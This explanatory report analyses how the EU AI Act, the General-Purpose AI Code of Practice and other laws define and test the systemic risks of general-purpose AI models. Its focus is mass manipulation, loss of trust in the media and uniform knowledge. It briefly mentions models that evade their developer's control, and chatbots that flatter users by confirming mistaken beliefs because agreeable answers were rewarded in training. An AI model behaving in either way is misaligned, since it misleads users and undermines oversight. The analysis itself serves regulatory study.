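# Defining and evaluating the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models in regulation

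## Terms and duties in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which many companies build into their own products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term broad enough to cover biological weapons, mass persuasion, a loss of trust in the media and a narrowing of what people know. Engineers can test before release whether a model gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen. The same legal duty may apply to risks that have no comparable test, such as a fall in a country's trust in its newspapers over the next five years.

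The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and simplifications among the main changes. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the definitions for general-purpose models did not change.

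### Models and systems

A language model is a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters, that turns input text into output text. A system is the product built around a model, with parts such as a chat window, a search tool, filters and a memory of earlier conversations. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around OpenAI's GPT models.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into a variety of other systems. How the developer brings it to market makes no difference. Models still in research or prototyping fall outside. The definition contains no number, but in practice the line sits at about 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.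 (A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.)

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free. A company outside the EU is a provider too if it places the model on the EU market. A "downstream provider" is a company that builds a system on top of a model, whether its own or someone else's.

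One company can therefore have both sets of duties. Under Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, when a provider builds its own model into its own product and sells the product, the model also counts as placed on the market. The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Since July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had sole charge of supervising systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

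The Act ties its systemic-risk duties to the model, which is a problem for societal harms in particular because people always use models through products. A chatbot's effect on somebody's vote may depend on what it stores about them and how often they talk to it. The way the product displays its sources partly determines whether it sends readers to newspapers or away from them.

### What makes a risk systemic

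Article 3 defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model can meet it one year and fall well short two years later without changing.

The definition of systemic risk builds on both terms. It first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On a strict reading, this excludes any harm that an older or smaller model could cause just as well. Expert-level help with a pathogen clearly qualifies if only the best models can give it, but misleading news articles are harder to include because cheap models have been able to write passable ones for years.

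The European Commission reads the clause less strictly. Its question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), follows recital 110 in giving disinformation at scale as an example of a systemic risk. It adds that some models behind the state of the art may also pose such risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. This reading could include more societal harms, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "specific".

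Next, the risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the model's reach, or from negative effects on public health, safety and security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Because reach and negative effects are alternatives, wide use of a model could be enough to make its impact significant, although there must still be some possible harm for there to be a risk. The negative effects need only be "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider cannot wait for damage to happen before acting.

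The AI Act's definition of systemic risk centres on the market and treats effects on society only as a source of market impact. The Act is internal-market legislation, and Article 1 gives better functioning of that market as its first purpose. Taken literally, the definition would cover a decline in public debate only if it also had a significant effect on the market. The European Commission's short explanation describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact, and does not mention the market. Article 3 does not define "reach" or "society as a whole", and it sets no threshold for a significant impact.

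Last, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through downstream providers to the organisations and people who use the finished systems. A political slant in one widely used model clearly meets this condition, because it turns up in every product built on that model. Uniform answers from several competing models are harder to classify. If most chatbots give roughly the same account of a historical event, the range of accounts people see narrows because of all the models together, not through any single value chain. The wording leaves unclear whether each provider then has a systemic risk to address or none does.

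### How a model comes under the duties

The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, which includes the 2026 amendments, classifies models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" if they have high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that their capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities should be established with appropriate tools and benchmarks.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the working threshold for counting a model as general-purpose. CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the 10^25 threshold. Compute is an attractive measure because developers know the figure early. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the preamble, explains that training takes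 long planning and an advance allocation of computing resources. Providers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that they will meet it.

The threshold is fixed at 10^25, but the definition it serves is relative to the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, more models will pass the threshold without being close to the most advanced. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when they no longer reflect the state of the art. The July 2026 amendment did not change the figure.

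According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. More compute has generally meant more capability, but the link between capability and societal harm is much less certain. A modest model in a popular messaging app may affect more people's reading habits than a stronger model that few people use. Six October 2025 reports from the Commission's Joint Research Centre covered the compute thresholds and reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

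Under *Article 52*, a provider may contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the European Commission finds the arguments insufficient. Part of the case is easy to make for a model that is plainly useless in biology or hacking. Showing that the model poses no risk to "society as a whole" is harder because there is no agreed way to measure that risk, so the vague definition puts the provider at a disadvantage.

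The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel. The criteria, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Annex XIII*, begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, mentions the number of business users and end users. This last criterion comes closest to societal harm, but it measures only how many people use a model, not how the model affects them. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

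The term "model with systemic risk" is misleading in one respect, because a model is classified by its capability or impact, whether or not it has caused harm or anyone has found a particular danger in it. Looking for actual risks is one of the provider's duties after classification.

### The four duties

All providers of general-purpose models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source releases. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four more. The provider must:

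- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these lie in the model's development, its release or its use
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures
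- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The evaluation duty presupposes a test that can be run on a model. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is wider because it also covers how people use the model. The article does not restrict the kind of evidence, so a survey or a field experiment could in principle count as much as a benchmark score.

Incident reporting is least suited to societal harms. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A gradual loss of trust in the news, for example, doesn't happen on a particular date or involve a malfunction. It will probably never appear in an incident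 report unless it also amounts to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

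### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is meant to explain what it means to assess and mitigate a systemic risk, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its first two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is for providers of models with systemic risk.

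The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET overstated the benefit of signing when it described it as a "presumption of conformity", because Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised European standards. *General-purpose AI models*, a reprint of the chapter as amended in July 2026, keeps the same wording. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

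By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies manage systemic risks under the Code, because the safety chapter is optional for providers that have no model with systemic risk and no plan to develop one, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

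The safety chapter requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risks, and to take each model through a cycle before release.

The cycle starts with each signatory identifying systemic risks. It must consider four "specified" ones: loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It must also list other risks that could stem from the model and decide which of them are systemic. Most societal harms are covered only if the signatory lists them and judges them to be systemic. For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

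In the analysis that follows, the signatory gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as published research, incident records and forecasts. It then evaluates the model, works out how the scenarios could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues apply their chapter only to models, but they say the assessment should also cover the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them.

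The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers, which are measurable levels it has set in advance in its Framework. The tiers can refer to what a model can do, what it tends to do, estimates of risk or other suitable measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). At least one tier must lie above anything the signatory's models have reached, and the signatory must leave a safety margin for errors in its testing and for safeguards that users may get around. The release can go ahead if the risk is acceptable; otherwise, the signatory adds mitigations and starts again from risk identification. After release, it keeps monitoring the model, and it reviews the Framework at least once a year.

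CSET notes that providers decide how much risk is acceptable, but argues that setting the risk tiers in advance stops them from changing that decision when a launch is near. This protection is limited because a signatory may update its Framework as long as it records and explains the change. Outsiders also have little to check providers' decisions against. In November 2026, three civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

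It is fairly clear what a tier for cyber offence could look like. For example, a model might reach it by breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and testers can set up such a network and let the model try. It is much less clear how a provider should define tiers for trust in the news or the variety of ideas in circulation, which depend on many things besides its model and change over years. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment, so missing evidence is no reason to leave a risk out. But a provider still has to set a level, measure something against it and decide whether to release the model. It is unclear whether duties designed around capabilities that a company can test can also cover harms that appear only in society.

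## How the legal texts define societal harms

The independent chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups drafted the Code and had to decide which harms a model provider should be responsible for. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Over that time they considerably changed the wording on persuasion, trust in the media and shared knowledge. The texts are firm evidence of what signatories would have had to do at each stage, but weaker evidence of why the wording changed, because the drafters explained only some of their changes.

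In the table, "mandatory" means that every signatory had to treat the harm as a systemic risk.

| Harm | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Disinformation or false content | Mandatory, together with manipulation | Not named | Example to consider |
| Interference with elections or democracy | Mandatory, as an example of manipulation | Mandatory, as an example of manipulation | Example to consider, and a possible effect of manipulation |
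| Loss of trust in the media | Mandatory, as an example of manipulation | Not named | Not named |
| Uniform or oversimplified knowledge | Mandatory, as an example of manipulation | Only where a campaign distorts knowledge | Not named |
| Illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Example to consider |
| Harm to public mental health | Not named | Not named | Example to consider |

### The first draft

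*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale discrimination, and "persuasion and manipulation". The entry on persuasion also covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation "with risks to democratic values and human rights". It gave election interference, "loss of trust in the media" and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as examples.

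Among these examples, election interference is deliberate, but trust in the media can fall without anyone intending it, and knowledge could become more uniform simply because millions of people ask the same few chatbots similar questions. The drafters had put these two slow, unplanned harms under a heading about deliberate influence, so the harms were easy to lose once the drafters narrowed the heading.

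Elsewhere, the drafters made more room for slow harms. Their list of risk attributes allowed for harm that is unintentional, develops gradually and has no clear actor behind it. Their sources of risk included confabulation (a model's tendency to state invented things as fact) and feedback loops in the use of data and model outputs. They had no test yet for what belonged on the main list, and asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

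Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used website for sharing AI models, objected to most of the list. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments published on 12 December, called large-scale persuasion and manipulation "too context-dependent to be meaningfully evaluated or mitigated at the model level". The same generated paragraph might be a school exercise, an advertisement or part of a foreign influence operation. Its effect depends on who sends it, to whom and through which channel, none of which a provider can see when testing the model.

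Hugging Face's wider complaint was that three of the six categories assumed malicious users exploiting dangerous capabilities. It expected most systemic harm to come unintentionally from immature or inappropriate commercial use on a very large scale. It suggested grouping risks by how they arise: the use of AI in critical settings, weaknesses in information security, and abuse that AI makes much cheaper. This grouping includes misinformation campaigns as an example under information security but omits trust in the media and uniform knowledge. Hugging Face also wanted independent researchers to do most of the risk research, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, with developers supplying information about their models.

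Hugging Face has a stake in this question because many developers on its site publish models whose later use they cannot control. Its argument is still serious, though it is stronger for evaluating harms than for mitigating them. A provider cannot observe a model's effect on an election from its laboratory, but it can train the model to refuse some requests for deceptive propaganda without knowing where the text would be used. The argument also gives no reason to think the harm is unlikely. If the argument is right, someone other than the provider has to collect much of the evidence, as Hugging Face proposed.

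### The selection criteria

The second draft followed a week later, on 19 December 2024, according to the European Commission. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) changed the category to "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and required it to be specific to capabilities such as autonomy, persuasion and manipulation. Its examples were large-scale election interference and "coordinated and sophisticated manipulation campaigns" that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. The entry now mentioned knowledge only as something a campaign might distort. It no longer mentioned loss of trust in the media or used the words "disinformation" and "misinformation".

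The drafters also answered their own open question by publishing the considerations behind the list. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, although here they wrote only "significant impact" and left out "on the Union market", which the final Code restored. Others concerned the nature of the harm:

- high velocity, meaning that the harm may outpace existing safeguards and decision-making
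- compounding or cascading effects
- irreversibility
- asymmetric impact, meaning that a small group or a few events can do great damage.

The remaining considerations were practical. The risk should be recognised in major international frameworks, such as those of the OECD and the United Nations, and existing work by providers, scientists or others should show that at least parts of it can be assessed. The risk should also be "assessable at the level of model providers", meaning that methods for assessing it "exist or can reasonably be developed". The drafters accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it.

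Their note on the changes gives no reason for removing trust in the media and uniform knowledge, but the criteria may be the reason. Trust in newspapers usually changes over years, so it does badly on velocity, and it has so many causes that a provider would struggle to isolate its own model's effect. Uniform knowledge does somewhat better, because a provider can at least compare its model's answers for variety, and a loss of variety might be hard to reverse. But it is also gradual, and it can arise without a small group of people setting it off. The first draft's list of attributes merely described risks as gradual or sudden, intended or unintended, whereas the new considerations treated speed and asymmetry as reasons to include a risk.

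Very little of this comes from the Act, whose definition does not require speed or the existence of a test. Practical criteria can also be circular. If a harm is left off the list because nobody can test for it, providers have less reason to fund new tests, and the harm will probably be left out again at the next revision. The phrase "can reasonably be developed" reduces this problem but does not remove it.

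In a box inserted into the draft, the AI Office raised a different concern. It pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code, so the list and some of the considerations might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

### The third draft and the protests

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) had signatories commit to "selecting" systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Hugging Face's comments on the draft list four compulsory risks, the same four as in the final Code. Large-scale discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to a separate list of risks "for potential consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025).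 The research and advocacy group CAIDP said threats to democratic processes had also become optional.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, described effects that went well beyond the list itself. A provider would consider an optional risk if the risk was reasonably foreseeable, and would select it only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The provider would not have to set risk tiers for a risk it did not select, so it would not have to define a level of that risk at which it would hold back a release. Independent assessors would not necessarily cover the unselected risks, because they had to examine only the risks the provider had identified.

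One reason the drafters gave was that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", and they named the EU's laws on data protection, digital services and digital markets. Another was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter whose signatories included the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, quotes this second argument.

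There was also a legal reason, which the chairs and vice-chairs explained most clearly in their statement on publishing the final version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They describe the core of the Act's definition as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

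CDT reviewed the other laws and found that the Digital Services Act covers a model provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to systems, and a chatbot built on a model with systemic risk may fall outside them. Even for a high-risk system, the provider has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information, which may not include a fault deep in the underlying model.

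CDT's reply is convincing, especially for societal harms. A company that sells access to its model and leaves others to build products with it may influence what millions of people read without running a platform. Data protection law does little to help when a model gives everyone the same simplified account of a war, because this need not involve personal data.

CDT argued that some risks to rights come from advanced capabilities. It cited research on prejudice against African American English, which found that larger models understood the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, a social harm can grow with capability and so meet even the drafters' narrow test. CDT offered no similar evidence for trust in the media or uniform knowledge.

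*Civil society's urgent warning* replied mainly to the other reasons. It said that nearly all the company frameworks in question did nothing meaningful about human rights or child sexual abuse material, so they were a poor basis for complying with the Act. It rejected the view that such risks are the system provider's responsibility, arguing that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have, and that developers influence these risks when they train and adjust a model. Its signatories also suspected that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign.

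Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament and the Council also protested in a letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that became public on 25 March 2025. They accused the drafters of confusing which models the duties cover with which risks providers must assess. They argued that a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the duties apply. If the duties apply, the provider must assess every systemic risk the model may pose, including risks to democracy, with no further narrowing of those risks.

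This reading fits the Act's purpose well, along with recital 110, which mentions democratic processes and disinformation. It fits Article 3 less well, because that article defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the models. EU courts interpret a law from its wording, context and purpose, and are not bound by what negotiators later say they meant.

The protests were about discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse material and democracy. Neither CDT nor the signatories of the civil-society letter asked for the list to include trust in the media or uniform knowledge again. But the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the drafters had narrowed the range of risks and "considerably diluted" the safeguards since the first draft.

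### Harmful manipulation in the final Code

The drafters kept the four compulsory risks in the final version and made the other list somewhat more binding. In Appendix 1.1, Samwald and colleagues adopt the five types of risk in the Act's definition and give examples that signatories "will draw upon" when compiling their own lists. The examples include democratic processes, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, concentration of power, and false or radicalising content. Under the third draft, a provider could treat such risks as suggestions. It must now work from them, but it can still conclude that none is systemic.

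Appendix 1.4 defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must be aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Samwald and colleagues emphasise influence over several turns of conversation and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. They add that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

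Because of the word "enabling", a provider must consider what other people might do with its model. WITNESS had already read the third draft this way. In its reading, if there is a reasonable possibility that someone could use a model for manipulation, the provider must address the risk, even if it designed the model for something else.

"Strategic" is the most restrictive word in the definition, because it implies that someone, or perhaps the model itself, is pursuing an aim. It is doubtful whether the definition covers a chatbot that confirms its users' mistaken beliefs because people rated agreeable answers higher during training. Such a chatbot might have a large effect on a population even if there is no strategy behind its behavior.

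The Code also has no standard for telling "distortion" apart from other changes in belief. A model that talks thousands of people out of a conspiracy theory changes beliefs through persuasion and on a large scale, but most people would not call this a distortion. Nor does the Code give a figure for a "large population". It mentions decision-makers, which the second draft did not, so a harm can count without reaching the public, and manipulating a handful of ministers or central bankers might be enough.

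This definition is easier to turn into a test than the December 2024 wording, which referred to "harmful distortions of public discourse". A researcher can let a model talk to volunteers over several turns and measure their beliefs before and afterwards. However, the condition of public debate is no longer part of the description of the harm, and is now something that manipulation "could undermine".

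The definition covers a loss of trust in the media only if somebody intends it. A campaign to convince voters that every newspaper lies would qualify. A fall in trust because readers could no longer tell real reports from generated ones would not, unless somebody had planned that result. If models make what people know more uniform, that also falls outside the definition unless somebody deliberately uses them to spread a single account.

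Both could still enter a provider's assessment through Appendix 1.1, as risks to freedom of information, to democratic processes or to society as a whole. Some of the Code's other lists would support including them. Samwald and colleagues list among the sources of risk a model's tendency to produce misinformation or "obscure sources of information", which directly affects how people know where their news comes from. They have also added reach to the characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic, and dropped the second draft's practical criteria, so the absence of an established test no longer counts against a risk. But each risk must first meet the Act's own definition.

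Signatories are still working out what the compulsory category of harmful manipulation means in practice. The agenda for the third meeting of their taskforce with the Commission included how to identify scenarios of such manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### The legal critiques

The scope of the definition depends heavily on the word "specific", and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) examine its possible meanings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If the whole category of risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, very little qualifies, because older models can already support disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. If the risk only has to come from a capability that advanced models have, even one they share with older models, then ordinary text generation is enough,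 and hallucinations and large-scale discrimination would fall within the definition.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer that generous reading but do not think it is the law. The Act ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term meant ordinary text generation, and the AI Office's guidelines treat these capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. In their view, a risk is specific if its level, meaning its probability and severity taken together, is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others. This fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110's statement that systemic risks increase with capabilities.

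On this reading, the legal question becomes empirical. Mass persuasion qualifies as a systemic risk if the newest models persuade markedly better than their predecessors or make effective persuasion available to many more people. The result could be perverse for uniform knowledge, which is not a systemic risk if old and new models give equally uniform answers, however serious the risk may be. Hacker and colleagues accept that a high risk does not count when it is roughly the same across models. Loss of trust in the media is even harder to classify, because one would have to know how much of it each generation of models had caused.

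The authors also argue for a broader reading of the requirement of an effect on the Union market. A narrow reading would cover only commercial interests. They prefer to treat the market as a legal construct with fundamental rights among its basic elements, so that serious damage to those rights also damages the market. They concede that the wording leaves the question open and that an impact on the market must still be shown separately. The argument works better for discrimination, which is plainly a rights issue, than for a gradual loss of variety in what people know.

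They propose amending the Act to define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and to state separately which models the duties cover. There can be good practical reasons to regulate only the largest models, such as sparing small companies, but these do not show that smaller models are harmless. The lawmakers who wrote to Virkkunen wanted the same separation and believed the Act already contained it. If Hacker and colleagues are right about the present text, the drafters had the stronger argument about the word "specific". The drafters could still have kept discrimination on the compulsory list, since it may well become more serious as models improve, and Hacker and colleagues regard its absence as a significant gap.

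Hacker and colleagues' own account of systemic risk includes harms that several models cause together. They distinguish failures of one widely used model from failures that occur in many models at once because developers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Uniform answers across competing chatbots would count as the second kind.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, focuses more on who decides what "systemic risk" means. The Act leaves the term so open that the Code and, in practice, the companies assessing their own models determine what it covers. Carey expects these companies to concentrate on risks they can quantify and model technically. His main example is the third draft of the Code, which demoted fundamental rights.

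The drafting history only partly supports this. The second draft included discrimination on a compulsory list whose criteria included whether a risk could be assessed, but the drafters later removed it. They kept manipulation, even though Hugging Face objected that nobody could evaluate it properly at model level. The drafters' view of what is specific to advanced models, and their wish to leave some risks to other laws, explain these two decisions better than measurability does. Carey's explanation more closely fits what happened to trust in the media and uniform knowledge.

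He also notes that, because the Act separates models from systems, a system built on a model with systemic risk may escape close oversight unless it falls into a predefined high-risk category. A general chatbot that answers questions about the news is a likely example, since answering such questions is not in itself a high-risk use. This gap weakens the drafters' case for leaving societal risks to the rest of the Act.

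### Other laws

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, names societal harms more directly. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. They must also assess the spread of illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, public health and minors. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it has no "most advanced" criterion and does not require an effect on the market. But the DSA does not define systemic risk, and its preamble gives little detail on civic discourse. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among member states over platforms' responsibility for political speech.

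Article 34 clearly covers mass persuasion that affects elections or public debate. It does not name loss of trust in the media, but this fits under civic discourse, and Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, included a lack of trust in "governments, media & online platforms" in its report on civic and electoral risks. Uniform knowledge fits more loosely, under the freedom and pluralism of the media, which the article lists among the rights to protect. Platforms may apply the article more narrowly than it is written. CDT cites an early analysis of their first risk reports, which found that the platforms had concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of their own services.

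The DSA and the AI Act can also apply to the same product, such as a very large search engine with a built-in chatbot. In such cases, Recital 118 of the AI Act treats the DSA assessment as the main one but allows for systemic risks that this assessment does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn against separate assessments, because a platform's recommendation system can spread a model's biased or harmful output to millions of people.

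Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, whatever the size of the model behind them. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or the effect of the technique, so the article is broader in this respect than the Code, which refers to "strategic" distortion. The article covers mass persuasion only where it leads to harmful decisions, and does not cover a general loss of trust or a narrowing of knowledge.

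The American laws set thresholds for casualties and financial damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with CBRN weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the thresholds at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, again through CBRN weapons or criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own. Providers can tell fairly easily what these definitions cover, and none of the three societal harms is covered.

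China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate content directly. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate prohibited material, which includes incitement to subvert state power and false and harmful information. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures therefore cover mass persuasion, though the state decides which persuasion is harmful. They do not mention loss of trust in the media. They may increase the risk of uniform knowledge, since models that must all follow the same political values will tend to give similar answers on political subjects.

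## Tests of the model without human participants

Harmful manipulation is the only one of the societal harms above that every signatory of the Code must assess, so they all need a way to measure it. The cheapest way is to have other models play the people that the model being tested talks to, and judge what it writes. A company can run such a test before release, finish it in minutes, and include subjects that no ethics board would let researchers test on volunteers.

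A valid test must measure what it is meant to measure (construct validity). A test of manipulation that actually rewards long, fluent answers does not do this, however carefully the testers run it. The result must also come from the model rather than a flaw in the set-up (internal validity), and it must hold outside the test (external validity).

### From capability to a change in society

Several things have to happen before a model's ability to manipulate people changes a society.

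| Link in the chain | Question | Can a test of the model alone answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model manipulate people when pushed to its limit? | In part |
| Propensity | How often does it try to in ordinary use? | Yes, if the test resembles ordinary use |
| Exposure | How many people receive the messages, and who are they? | No, this takes data on use |
| Effect on a person | Do their beliefs or actions change? | Only with a simulated person |
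| Persistence | Is the change still there weeks later? | No |
| Change in society | Do the changes add up to a different election result or a poorer public debate? | No |

Even a model's capability to manipulate people is hard to test without human participants, because a message is persuasive only if it changes somebody's mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning it takes two parties. They conclude that benchmarks alone cannot evaluate it.

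### The Code's standards for tests

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to base their measurable risk tiers at least partly on capabilities. Samwald and colleagues allow other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, except the four specified risks. A signatory could therefore adopt a qualitative rule for loss of trust in the news, but for harmful manipulation, one of the four, it must find a capability it can measure.

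The estimate of probability and severity under Measure 3.4 can be as simple as a word such as "moderate", or it can be a probability distribution.

Appendix 3 sets three standards for the tests themselves:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible and free from flaws of method. A signatory can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different prompts, and figures on how far human annotators agree.
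- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. The signatory might document how the test differs from real conditions.
- Reproducibility means that other researchers get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

This list omits construct validity, and its definition of external validity covers the model's behaviour, not its effect on people. A count of appeals to fear could meet the definition by matching how often the model makes such appeals in real conversations, even if they persuade nobody. Measure 3.2 of the Code partly fills the gap by calling for methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk" and including a model's effects among the things to assess. This gives the AI Office some basis for asking for more than the list requires.

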